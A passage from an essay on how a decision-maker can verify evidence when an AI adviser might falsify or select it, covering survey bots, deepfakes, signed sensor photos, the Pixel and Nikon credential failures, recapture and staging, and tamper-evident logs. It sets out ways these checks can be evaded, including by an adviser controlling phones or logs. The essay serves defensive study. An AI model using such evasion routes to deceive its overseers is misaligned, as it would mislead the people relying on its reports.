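Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide a better comparison because they first tried their tests on 211 people in person. The tests included typing rhythm and hidden instructions that only software would read, and 2.4% of these people failed at least one of the five most effective tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Mechanical Turk, though some of those who failed may have been people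 pasting in text. Outside experts designed six agents without seeing the tests, and all six failed. A seventh agent, whose designer knew the tests, was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey and participants earned only $1.

Zhang and colleagues take this cost as a reason to think such agents are rare. That reasoning is good for people who answer surveys to earn money, but the cost wouldn't stop someone who wanted to change a result. At that price, 97 false answers would cost about $600, although the buyer would also need accounts that the panel accepted and invited.

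Westwood thinks polls that sample from a list of postal addresses are probably immune to such agents, but a real resident can still ask a chatbot what to answer. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some of them may not have used AI, but the minister would still get better answers by sending interviewers to a few hundred households.

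### Recordings and honest witnesses

A keeper who saw the water can also lie about it. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings help keep people honest. Sometimes a recording corrects a particular lie. Richard Nixon denied any early knowledge of the Watergate cover-up until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. More often, Rini thinks, recordings work without anyone playing them, because witnesses know a camera may have been running and so take more care.

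Rini fears that deepfakes, recordings fabricated with learned models, will undermine both effects. If viewers have to trust whoever made a video, the video becomes another form of testimony and can't serve as an independent check on testimony.

Habgood-Coote (2023) replies in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that recordings never had that independence. People have manipulated photographs throughout the history of photography, but viewers could still learn from news photographs because newsrooms treated manipulation as unprofessional and punished it. Trust in a thermometer similarly depends on the people who designed, made and maintained it. Habgood-Coote accepts that deceptive deepfakes make video less reliable, but sees this mainly as a problem of enforcing social rules. He also suggests that witnesses can check one another, so losing video as an independent check need not be a disaster.

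Suppose the keeper filmed the gallery and his phone used AI to sharpen the film. On Rini's account, the film can't settle a dispute about the keeper's honesty if the minister has only his word that it is accurate. He also has less reason to be careful if he can dismiss any embarrassing film as AI-made, although even a small chance of exposure may deter him. On Habgood-Coote's account, the minister should look at the rules: which camera settings the ministry allows, whether keepers must disclose AI help, and what happens to those who conceal it.

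Habgood-Coote is probably right about where trust in recordings came from, but to enforce rules, someone has to discover when people break them, using evidence the rule-breakers didn't produce. Rini wanted recordings to provide roughly that kind of evidence. Rules are also better at preventing lies than honest mistakes. Many of the Pixel owners who posted AI-sharpened eclipse pictures didn't know what their phones had done, so a rule would have had to bind the manufacturer. Two keepers also can't check each other very well if both asked the same chatbot what they had seen.

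### Whom the minister should ask

The most valuable human source is a named person who was at the scene, answers questions face to face and has something to lose by lying. Such a person can report first-hand observations, which AI affects least, whereas an engineer who has only studied the ministry's dashboard offers a conclusion drawn from records that the minister already doubts. Meeting the witness rules out a cloned voice and makes it much harder for him to use a chatbot to compose his answers.

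She should ask what he saw before she asks what he thinks it means or mentions the adviser's report. For example, she could ask how far along the tunnel the water began and whether it was brown or clear. A chatbot that wrote his note from "more water in gallery" could only guess at such details, but he can remember some and admit that he has forgotten others. Another keeper who was there, or a visit to the gallery, could confirm them. Memory is fallible even without AI. In Rini's example of the Kennedy assassination, people in the crowd were sure they had heard shots from different places.

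A keeper's name matters because he can lose his job or his reputation over a false report. But if the minister also punishes honest mistakes, keepers will have a reason to let the assistant write "within normal limits". The minister can question perhaps ten of the 4,000 keepers in a day, and if the adviser chooses those ten, it has selected her evidence even if they all tell the truth.

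## Records signed by the camera or sensor

The minister can question only about ten keepers a day, but all 4,000 gauges could sign every reading they take. Some phones already sign their owners' photographs. A signature protects data only from the moment of signing, and the protection fails if someone can use the key to sign data that the sensor never recorded. Engineers were working on both problems long before generative AI, because one nuclear power wanted to put instruments on another's territory.

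### Instruments on a rival's territory

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so other countries can detect it with seismometers. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, examined what seismometers inside the Soviet Union would add to monitoring a test ban. Nearby instruments pick up weaker explosions, but the host country controls the land they stand on and the cables leading out. It could replace the recording of a test with an earlier recording of quiet ground. The office therefore wanted a network that could defeat any credible attempt to "evade or spoof" it.

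The host has reason for distrust too, because if the instrument encrypts its data, the host can't tell whether it is sending only ground movements or also, say, the radio traffic of a nearby base. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes how two sides can rely on the same data even if each assumes that the other will cheat. Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, assumes that the instrument works and considers only manipulation of its data, such as forging, changing or resending a message.

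The first step is to send the readings unencrypted, each followed by a code that the instrument computes from the reading and a secret key. The host can read everything, but if it changes a reading, the code will fail the other side's check. The host may still suspect that the codes carry hidden information. If the instrument can produce two valid codes for the same reading, its choice between them can carry one bit that the host can't see. Ten readings can carry ten bits, enough to identify one of 1,024 missile silos. Simmons had earlier named such a hidden route a subliminal channel.

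A shared secret key also has the same weakness here as in encrypted messages. Either holder can compute a valid code, so the code can't prove to anyone else which of them made it. If the monitoring country accused the host country of conducting a nuclear test, the host could claim that its accuser had made up the recording. Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, compare shared-key codes with digital signatures for the tablets that test-ban inspectors would carry. They require that a sender can't later deny having sent the data, which a shared key can't ensure.

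A digital signature avoids this, but whoever built the instrument may have kept a copy of the secret key. Simmons proposes that each party supply its own signing unit, and that a record be accepted only if every unit's code is valid. Each party then needs to trust only its own unit, and nobody can forge a record unless all the parties collude.

Countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. That year a Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended digital signatures for a treaty with many members, and signing the data at every critical station. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, now has station software that authenticates data at more than 100 monitoring sites, where small hardware devices hold the keys.

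Physical security matters as much as cryptography. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes equipment in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that detects intruders. The station sends the state of the switch along with its measurements. Analysts also look for sudden changes in the background noise and compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. This comparison can catch some deceptions that a signature can't. If someone shook the ground beside one seismometer to imitate an earthquake, the other stations wouldn't record it.

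For smaller treaty sensors, such as door switches, motion detectors and cameras, Sandia National Laboratories (2019) set out a stricter design in which the sensor signs all data at the source and numbers every message. Its enclosure destroys the secret signing key if it detects tampering. If number 37 of a gauge's 96 daily readings never arrived, the minister would know roughly when the gap occurred. If someone opened the gauge's box, the gauge could no longer sign readings. Someone could still stage readings with a tank of still water, because that wouldn't require opening the box.

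### Content Credentials

Consumer cameras mostly follow another scheme, the Content Credentials standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Content Credentials are signed information about a media file's origin and edits that travels with the file. When the camera has finished a picture, it adds statements about the device, the time and any use of AI, and signs the picture and the statements together. A certificate from an authority on an agreed list links the camera's public key to its maker. If someone edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a signed record of the changes.

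Google's Pixel 10 was the first phone to support signed credentials in its own camera app, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026). In May 2026 Google announced that it would extend the credentials to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, and Meta confirmed that Instagram would label pictures taken with a camera. Mobil's *Omvänd teknik ska göra bilder mer pålitliga* explains that the Pixel uses a separate security chip, the Titan M2, to give each picture its own signature, which outsiders can't link to the photographer or to the photographer's other pictures.

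The phone signs the picture only after processing it. If generative zoom has turned the smudge on the keeper's staff into a crisp 8, the phone signs the picture with the 8 in it. The credential records that AI was used, but the minister sees that record only if her software displays it.

A missing credential doesn't show that a photo was forged, because most cameras in use can't produce one and many apps discard it when they shrink a photo.

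### Valid credentials on false pictures

In September 2025 a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III would put a valid credential on a picture it had not taken. The fault lay in one of the camera's ordinary functions, so exploiting it required no hacking. Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked all the certificates it had issued. This was probably the only safe response, but it was hard on honest users, because once a maker revokes every certificate, a signature can no longer distinguish a genuine photograph from a false one.

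The Pixel case of August 2026 involved phones with compromised software. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, security researcher David Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image that a public checking tool accepted as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. He also posted a video that YouTube labelled as "captured with a camera". He chose the Pixel because its camera app held the highest security rating in C2PA's testing programme.

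The secret key never left the Pixel's security chip. But the chip receives pictures from the phone's software, not directly from the camera, and it signs whatever it receives. An office seal locked in a safe has the same weakness if a dishonest clerk can bring documents to be stamped. Both cases show that protecting a key from theft does not prevent its misuse by the system around it.

Google tries to prevent misuse with *attestation*, a signed statement by a device about its own hardware or software state. Before Google's servers give a phone the means to sign pictures, the phone has to attest that nobody has unlocked its start-up software and that its updates are recent. Buchanan points out that someone who takes over a phone through a software flaw can leave both conditions unchanged, so the attestation can be true even though an attacker controls the phone.

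Google can repair software flaws, but Buchanan argues that they now appear faster than Google can fix them, partly because AI helps people find them. Flaws in the hardware of phones already sold are mostly permanent. Buchanan had reported the problems at least 90 days before he published them. When he published them, the label on his video disappeared, and he presumed that Google had removed it by hand. He then posted another video. A week later, Google extended Content Credentials to its chat app (The News International, *Google Messages adds AI-detection to every chat photo*, 2026), which lets more people check a photo's history where they receive it but doesn't make that history harder to forge.

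The time in a credential can also mislead. Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, altered an image after an independent server had timestamped it. The image still carried a valid timestamp, and none of the checking tools he tried flagged it.

Despite these failures, the credentials still have some use to the minister. A keeper who only wants to save himself a walk is unlikely to take over his own phone, and a valid credential would expose a clumsy edit by anyone who handles the record before it reaches the minister. The credential is much weaker evidence if the possible forger is an intelligence service, which Buchanan expects to keep unpublished flaws in reserve. It would be equally weak if the possible forger were an adviser that could control the keepers' phones, because one method of attack might work on thousands of them at once.

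### Apple's Reference Image, step by step

In September 2026, Apple (2026) announced Apple Reference Image, a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro that moves the first signature into the image sensor. The system signs twice, once before processing and once after. In a technical paper, Apple (2026) explains that signing only the raw sensor data produces nothing people can look at, while signing only the finished picture lets malicious software replace the data before it is signed.

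When the sensor first starts up on the production line, it generates its own pair of keys and never releases the secret one. Apple certifies the public key. Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* explains that Apple also records which sensor belongs to which phone, so that nobody can move a genuine sensor into other equipment and pass off the result as an iPhone photo.

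The keeper has to turn the feature on in the settings and select Reference Mode in the camera. The sensor then restarts in a restricted state in which its built-in software can't modify the data. When he takes the picture, the sensor signs the pixel values before they reach the phone's operating system. A compromised operating system could still change the values, but the signature would no longer match, which fixes the weakness that the Pixel case exposed.

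Some information, such as the focal length and the boundaries of a digital zoom, comes from elsewhere in the phone. The phone's security chip, which Apple calls the Secure Enclave, signs these values separately, and they can't change the pixels.

The phone's own clock plays no part in proving when the keeper took the picture. Instead, the phone regularly asks an Apple server for a signed timestamp, on average every 15 minutes, and keeps the latest one. After the picture it requests another. If *L* is the time of the first, *U* the time of the second and *t* the moment of capture, then

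L ≤ t ≤ U.

If the keeper's phone received a timestamp at 18:05 and another at 18:13, he took the picture between those times. Someone in control of the phone could use an older first timestamp or delay the second. Either would widen the window, but it would still include the true time as long as the second timestamp covers the picture's hash.

The time window can become too wide to be useful. If the keeper's phone gets its last timestamp at 8:50 and then has no signal in the gallery all morning, his pictures may carry a window from 8:50 to 13:00. According to Engadget, if the first timestamp is rejected, the window starts on 31 March 2026, before the feature existed. If the second is missing or invalid, the window runs until Apple's servers process the picture.

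The signed data stay on the phone as what Apple calls a secure digital negative. The owner can keep it indefinitely or let someone else develop it. To develop it, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff can't see what they process. The servers check both signatures, the match between sensor and phone, and the timestamps. They then estimate the missing colours, correct for the lens, adjust the brightness and compress the picture. The result usually looks duller than the phone's ordinary photo. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) reports that Apple's final signature combines two methods, RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87. The second should resist quantum computers, which may one day be able to break the first.

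This moves the processing from a phone the minister can't inspect to servers she can't inspect either. *Imagen de referencia de Apple*, Faq-mac's Spanish translation of Apple's paper, says that outside experts can examine the servers' software. Apple enters each version in a public log that it can't rewrite without detection, and phones send data only to servers that attest to running a logged version. An earlier Apple post, *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, describes giving auditors and selected researchers early access to check Apple's promises about the system. Experts can therefore find out whether the servers estimate colours by fixed rules or with a learned model, though the minister has to rely on them to do so.

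If a forgery gets through, Apple can revoke one image or every image from one sensor. It could withdraw the pictures from a single keeper's phone without affecting those from the other 3,999, whereas Nikon had to withdraw all its certificates.

### AI in the checking process

Sam Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls the feature the most reliable method of capture yet for showing reality. Gregory has worked on such tools for more than a decade with the human rights group WITNESS and has contributed to C2PA. Apple briefed him before the launch. According to Gregory, Apple's checks themselves use AI, which matters to anyone who wants none in the channel. Besides checking the signatures, Apple runs the sensor data through an AI model that scores how closely they match what its sensors physically produce. Apple keeps the model's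 workings private, which Gregory finds defensible because publishing them would help forgers.

Each picture gets a score, and each sensor gets a running total. The total is useful because a flag on a single picture is weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the model flags 1% of genuine pictures and 30% of forged ones, and that one picture in 10,000 is forged. Among a million pictures, it would flag 30 of the 100 forgeries but also 9,999 genuine pictures, so a flagged picture would have only a 0.3% chance of being forged. Over 50 pictures from one sensor, an honest owner would average half a flag, while someone who forged all 50 would average 15. Apple could act on that difference with little risk of mistake. A forger who used a phone for only one picture would be much harder to catch this way.

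As described, the model cannot change a pixel, but it can influence which pictures keep their valid signature, which gives it some of what was called the power of selection in the adviser's case. The minister could reasonably accept this, since the model checks for unusual sensor data and has no apparent stake in the level of her reservoirs. Still, a Reference Image lets her detect tampering but is not free of AI involvement.

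Gregory also reports that after development the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the owner recovers it. The negative is the closest thing to a raw record in the process. Once it is erased, nobody can develop it again with other software or look for a fault in Apple's processing. If the minister wants her engineers to be able to do this, she should tell the keepers to recover their negatives and keep them.

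### What a valid signature leaves open

If Apple's system works as described, a valid signature shows that a particular kind of sensor recorded the pixels within a stated period, and that the picture was made from those pixels using only the servers' permitted processing. The table applies this to the staff photo.

| What someone does | What the minister finds |
|---|---|
| Changes a digit in the finished reference image | The final signature fails |
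| Edits the keeper's ordinary photo | The reference image beside it still shows the original digit |
| Replaces the data between the sensor and the operating system | The sensor's signature fails before Apple develops the picture |
| Presents last week's photo as tonight's | The time window begins last week |
| Photographs a false picture on a screen tonight | A valid image, unless Apple's private check catches it |
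| Paints new numbers on the staff | A valid image |
| Points the camera at the dry half of the gallery | A valid image |
| Takes ten photos and sends the most reassuring one | A valid image |

The last case shows a conflict between privacy and completeness. Sandia's treaty sensors number their messages, but Apple designed its system so that an outsider can't tell whether two reference images came from the same phone. This protects a photographer who might face arrest for documenting police violence, but it also means the minister can't work out from one image that the keeper took nine others. She could require a photo of the same staff from the same spot every hour, so that she would notice a missing hour regardless of what the phone reveals.

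Framing is harder to control, because even a perfect record of the light that reached the sensor excludes everything behind the camera. The mode also works only with the phone's main camera, so a keeper standing on the crest can't use the telephoto lens to photograph a staff far below him.

### Photographs of screens

The obvious way around a sensor signature is recapture, which means photographing a screen or print so that a genuine camera records a false scene. In August, when Apple's feature was still a rumour, Buchanan predicted that Apple's control over both hardware and software might push forgers towards photographing screens. Developers raised the same objection after the launch, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

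The time window gives no protection, because the keeper did take the picture tonight. A window of only eight minutes would even make a false image of the staff more credible.

Gregory writes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether its fraud check looks for recapture. Other capture apps have included such a check for some time. A model that examined only the sensor's physical characteristics would presumably pass the picture, since a real Apple sensor took it. To detect recapture, the software has to find signs of the screen, such as its pixel grid, its flicker or the flatness of the scene. These signs can only show that recapture is likely, and the tool that looks for them is probably another learned model.

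Sony's system for news photographers adds depth information to the signed picture, so a checker can tell a real three-dimensional scene from a flat image of one. This should work well for a crowd in a street. It would help the minister less, because a painted staff on a concrete wall is nearly flat. She would need a wider view that included the railing, the spillway and the far bank.

She could also telephone the keeper, make up a four-digit number and ask him to write it on a sheet of paper and hold it beside the staff in the photo. That rules out a picture prepared before the call. It is less effective against image editors that can add a number to a false scene within minutes, so she would have to demand the photo almost at once.

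Even so, signing in the sensor makes large-scale deception much harder. A single command may be enough to change the reported levels of all 4,000 reservoirs in an unsigned database. Deceiving 4,000 signing cameras by recapture requires putting a false picture in front of each lens. An adviser made only of software would need people or machines at every dam to do this, and any of those people might reveal the deception. Deceiving the camera at one dam is still easy, though, and one dangerous dam is enough to cause a flood.

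### Staging

iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) notes that the feature can't determine whether someone staged the scene. A keeper who wants to hide a high water level can repaint the staff, and he needs no technical skill.

Comparing measurements, as the test-ban network does between its stations, may be a partial remedy. If a reservoir is really falling, more water is leaving than entering, and a gauge downstream should show the difference unless the water is evaporating or seeping away. To make the false level convincing, the keeper would have to stage that gauge as well. A second signed measurement of something physically connected to the water therefore helps the minister more than a second signature on the same photograph.

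### Trust in the maker

Apple designed the sensor, certifies its key, runs the time server, develops the negative, signs the result and decides what to revoke. Each step makes it harder for an outsider to forge a picture, but the minister depends on one company for all of them. She can have experts inspect the servers' software, but this won't show whether each sensor works as Apple describes or what criteria the private scoring model uses. According to InfoQ, developers also objected that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Engadget explains that Apple keeps a private record linking sensors to images, in a service that has no access to the pictures.

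Revocation is a sensible way to deal with forgeries, but it involves the same dependence, because a company could also revoke a genuine image by mistake or under government pressure. The image would still be on the minister's computer, but the check she relies on would fail.

Simmons's arrangement avoided this because no party had to trust another's unit. A ministry could apply the idea to its gauges by buying two sensors for each important dam, from unrelated makers and with separate keys. It would act on a reading only if both signatures were valid and the levels agreed. This would protect the ministry if one maker were dishonest or lost its keys, but it is expensive and doesn't help if someone lowers both probes into the same tank.

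Phones offer fewer options for this. The keeper could photograph the staff with both an iPhone and another company's camera, but few people will carry both. The minister should at least avoid relying on one company for both the advice and the evidence. If her adviser were Google's Gemini and the evidence were a signed Pixel photo, Google would also control the camera's software and credentials. That would make the check less independent of the adviser, though it wouldn't be a sign of deceit.

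### Availability and California's rule for 2028

Few keepers could use Apple's system today. Older iPhones lack the necessary sensor, and the iPhone 18 Pro went on sale, in more than 65 countries and regions, on 18 September 2026. The feature isn't available in China because of regulatory requirements, and Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026) reports that iPhone 18 Pro models in the European Union can't capture reference images either. By early October, outside researchers had had less than three weeks to test the phones that customers buy. The minister wouldn't need a new phone to view the result, because any Apple device with the 2026 system software can display it. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that Apple also lets other developers build the display into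 their apps.

California will require a simpler kind of record from far more devices. AB 853, a law signed in October 2025, covers cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028. These devices must offer to embed hidden information in what they record, and must do so by default. The information includes the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. Manufacturers have to comply only as far as is technically feasible and in line with widely adopted standards. From 2027, the law also forbids large online platforms from knowingly removing such information where they can technically avoid it.

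Makers usually sell the same models in many countries, so California's rule may also affect keepers outside the state. An opt-in feature such as Reference Image wouldn't satisfy the rule alone, because the law requires the information by default. A manufacturer could probably comply with credentials that the camera adds after processing, the kind that failed on the Z6III and the Pixel, because the law doesn't require a signature inside the sensor. The rule also doesn't cover older models, so the cameras already installed above the country's spillways can keep recording without credentials.

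## Tamper-evident logs and archives of raw data

The ministry can compute a file's hash as soon as the file arrives, even if it comes from an old camera that can't sign its files. But if the same database holds the file and the hash, whoever controls it can replace both. A signature doesn't prevent this, because someone with the signing key can sign a new version of Monday's reading on Friday and date it Monday. The minister needs a record of hashes that even the people who run it can't rewrite unnoticed.

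### Linked timestamps

Two researchers at Bellcore, an American telephone research company, worked out such a record before the web was in common use. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, compare it to a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to slip in an entry later. In their digital version, people send a document's hash to a time-stamping service, which never sees the document. The service signs and returns a numbered certificate,

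Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ),

where n is the certificate's number, tₙ the time, IDₙ the customer and yₙ the hash. The last item links the certificate to the one before it:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

The link in each certificate repeats the previous customer's details and adds a hash of the previous link. That link depends on the one before it, so each certificate depends on all the earlier ones.

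Suppose Monday's gauge readings have certificate 500 and the service has issued certificate 900 by Friday. If the service now swaps Monday's hash for another, certificate 501 no longer matches, and other customers already hold certificates 501 through 900. The service can't date a file ahead either, because next Monday's certificate has to include requests that nobody has sent yet. Haber and Stornetta admit that the service could still cheat in one way, by inventing a false chain long enough to exhaust anyone who checks it.

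Publishing the hash in a newspaper makes that trick much harder. According to a message that May (1994) forwarded to a mailing list, by the summer of 1994 the Bellcore team had printed a weekly hash in the Sunday *New York Times* for more than two years. A company called Surety later sold the service. In NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*, Haber explains that every bit of the printed hash depends on every request Surety had received since 1995. Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* adds that libraries around the world keep the newspaper, so customers can check a record without the company. To change Monday's readings unnoticed, a forger would have to change those paper copies too.

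A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain time. Haber and Stornetta therefore recommend stamping documents routinely, before anyone knows which ones will matter. After a flood, people might want to lower a gauge's reading from the night before, but the altered record would no longer match the hash already in print. Routine stamping does not protect against an adviser that falsifies readings as they come in.

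Timestamps can also outlast the hash function behind them if the ministry stamps its old records again with a better function when the old one looks likely to fail. The 1991 paper suggested stamping only the old certificate, but its authors later corrected this. The new stamp has to cover both the document and the old certificate, because someone who breaks the old function could find a different document that fits that certificate.

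### Merkle trees

Following a chain is slow if a million certificates lie between a record and the printed hash. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) replaced the chain with a tree of a kind that Ralph Merkle had used for a directory of keys. For four readings a, b, c and d, a program hashes each reading, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes the pairs:

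h(ab) = H(h(a), h(b))

h(cd) = H(h(c), h(d))

root = H(h(ab), h(cd)).

The ministry publishes only the root. To prove that reading a is among the four, it gives the minister a, h(b) and h(cd). Her program hashes a, combines the result with h(b) to get h(ab), combines that with h(cd) and compares the answer with the published root. If someone has changed a, the two won't match.

Each new level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving that one record is among about a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Proving that one reading is among a day's 384,000 gauge readings takes 19, and the minister has to keep only one 64-character root for each day.

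### Public logs

The largest system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate from a company called a certificate authority, which vouches that a public key belongs to the bank. A false certificate from any of the hundreds of authorities could let an attacker pose as the bank. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities record their certificates in public logs, which are Merkle trees that may only grow. The log's operator returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically 24 hours, and the major browsers require promises from at least two logs. The bank, or a monitoring service it hires, checks the logs for certificates the bank never requested. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) recounts how rogue certificates from the authority Symantec came to light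 this way.

An outsider can check, without rereading the whole log, that the operator has only added entries. *RFC 9162*, a specification for such logs by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example with seven entries. Someone who saved the root when the log held four entries already has the hash of the left half of the new tree. To compute the new root, she needs only one more hash, which covers the other three entries. If the operator has changed or removed any of the first four, her result will differ from the root the operator now publishes.

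### Why people have to compare roots

An operator can defeat this check by keeping two logs. It can show the minister a log in which one dam reads 39.8 metres, and show that dam's keeper a log in which the same reading is 41.8. Each log adds entries without changing old ones, and every proof is valid. The minister and the keeper can discover the fraud only by comparing the roots they received. If the operator has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, the two signatures together prove the fraud to anyone.

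Web browsers don't make this comparison. Researchers proposed that browsers exchange roots, a method called gossip, but nobody put it into use, partly because browsers have no standard way to contact one another. Treitz found that no major browser requests proof that a certificate is in the log. For Chrome users who have opted in, a monitor run by Google checks a random selection of certificates. People still have to trust the log operators for all other certificates. The browsers trust only seven or eight logs, and two dishonest ones could be enough to hide a false certificate.

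Newer logs use *witnesses*, computers that sign a log's root only if it is consistent with every root of that log they have signed before. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and a reader accepts a root only with ten signatures. Two conflicting roots would need 20 signatures in all, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would not do. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 witnesses held by different custodians. However, one team at Google designed and operates them, so a flaw in the design could affect all 15. The article calls for more independent organisations to run witnesses.

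Haber and Stornetta proposed in 1991 using a document's hash to select its witnesses effectively at random, so that a forger could not choose friendly ones. Even if nine in ten possible witnesses were corrupt, a forger who needed 500 signatures would have to try about 10²³ documents before the hash selected only corrupt witnesses.

People also need to compare roots over a channel that the operator doesn't control. Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026), in *Fortress*, explain why this is hard for users of a messaging service. If the service shows Alice and Bob different roots, it can also change the messages in which they compare them. Signing the messages helps only if Alice has Bob's real key, and when Bob gets a new phone, the service can send her a false key. Kucherenko and colleagues propose accepting a new key only if a majority of the user's contacts vouch for it, but they argue that each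 change of key still requires at least one exchange outside the service, such as scanning a code on a friend's phone in person. Their design also assumes that everyone is always online, so it isn't ready for use.

If the adviser ran both the log and the ministry's telephones, a call to the keeper would prove little. The minister could print each day's root in a newspaper and ask keepers to compare it with the root on their own screens. She would have to buy a paper copy herself, at a kiosk, because a digital edition might reach her through the same network.

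### False and missing entries

A log preserves whatever its operator enters. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* states, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." If someone has staged a gauge's reading, the log will preserve the false level and every proof will still be valid. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, calls logs "useless without monitoring". Someone who knows the truth has to read the entries. A website's owner can do this for the site's certificates, and a reservoir's keeper can compare the log with the painted staff each morning.

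The keeper can't rely on searching the log for his gauge's entries, because an ordinary log provides no proof that a search returned all of them. He needs a program that downloads every entry, recomputes the root and then picks out his gauge's. A day's entries fit in a few megabytes.

A log also cannot show that an entry is missing unless somebody expected that entry. If a gauge is supposed to report every fifteen minutes, anyone can see the gap when an hour's readings never arrive. But if a keeper writes a note only when something goes wrong, the log looks the same whether nothing happened or someone suppressed his note about brown water. The ministry can fix this by requiring a numbered note after every shift, even if it says only "nothing to report", and ringing the keeper when a note is missing.

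No one can tell from a gap alone what caused it. Valsorda warns that losing an original record looks exactly like refusing to hand it over. A broken radio likewise leaves the same gap as a deleted reading. If half a percent of readings fail to arrive on an ordinary day, 1,920 are missing, and someone could delete forty inconvenient readings without the loss standing out. Storms also interrupt radio links just when the water is rising. If a gauge stored its numbered readings in its own memory, an engineer could collect the missing ones later and see whether the weather or a person had caused the gap.

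Many logs hold only hashes, which saves space and protects privacy, so the ministry must also keep the files. A hash with no file proves that something existed but not what it contained. If each dam took one lossless photo of 4.1 megabytes every hour, the ministry would need about 394 gigabytes of storage a day for the photos and only 3 megabytes for the hashes. An official who wants to save money may delete the photos and keep the hashes, which would leave the log of little use.

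### Archives from before generative AI

A log the ministry starts today can't reveal changes made last year. For older material, people have begun to value archives made before generative AI became common, around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They often compare these archives to *low-background steel*. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air or oxygen, and after the first nuclear explosions in 1945, the air carried radioactive traces into new steel. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, some of it from sunken ships.

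In 2023, John Graham-Cumming, a British programmer, set up a website listing sources of text, pictures and code from before AI content became widespread. He named it after low-background steel, which was made before nuclear tests contaminated the air with radioactive particles. The sources include a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022 and a collection of public code that GitHub stored in a former Arctic coal mine in 2020. Lab News' *Epochs of contamination* also compares the Internet Archive, which has indexed more than a trillion web pages, to this steel. The comparison fits only the pages saved before AI content became widespread, because the Archive still collects new ones.

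Such an archive can settle what people had written by a certain date. If the adviser claims that a dam's designers expected water in the gallery, the minister can check the 1974 design report. She can also look up the height of the crest and the levels of past floods. She can't learn from the archive whether engineers have raised the crest since, or how high the water is tonight.

Old documents also contain mistakes. Someone may have scanned the design report years before ChatGPT on one of the Xerox machines that swapped digits. Automatic translation and machine-written spam are also older than ChatGPT, so an early date makes AI content much less likely but doesn't rule it out. The date needs evidence too, because anyone can label a new file "2019". A paper copy in a library or a hash in an old newspaper would be good evidence. Control of the archive matters as well, and the Internet Archive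 suffered a major cyberattack in 2024. If the ministry records the hashes of its old files in a log now, it can detect later changes but not earlier ones.

The comparison with steel is too hopeful in one respect, because an instrument can measure whether steel is radioactive, whereas software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so people have to rely on dates. Copying old text doesn't use it up, but the text becomes outdated, while old steel shields a radiation detector as well as it ever did. Atwell writes in *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* that detector builders now combine layers of shielding, underground sites and systems that reject unwanted signals, and don't search for shipwrecks.

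The minister might test the adviser by asking it about past floods and checking its answers against the archive. Good answers would be weak evidence that the adviser is reliable tonight, because it may have learned those documents in training.

### Reading raw data without AI

Even if the ministry has a complete, unaltered log of raw data, a person checking one reading per second would need almost 107 hours to get through a single day's gauge readings. The hourly photos would take even longer, because there are 96,000 a day and the raw data must be converted into pictures before anyone can look at them. If the ministry has an AI system read the data and report what it finds, the minister is again relying on an adviser's summary that she can't check.

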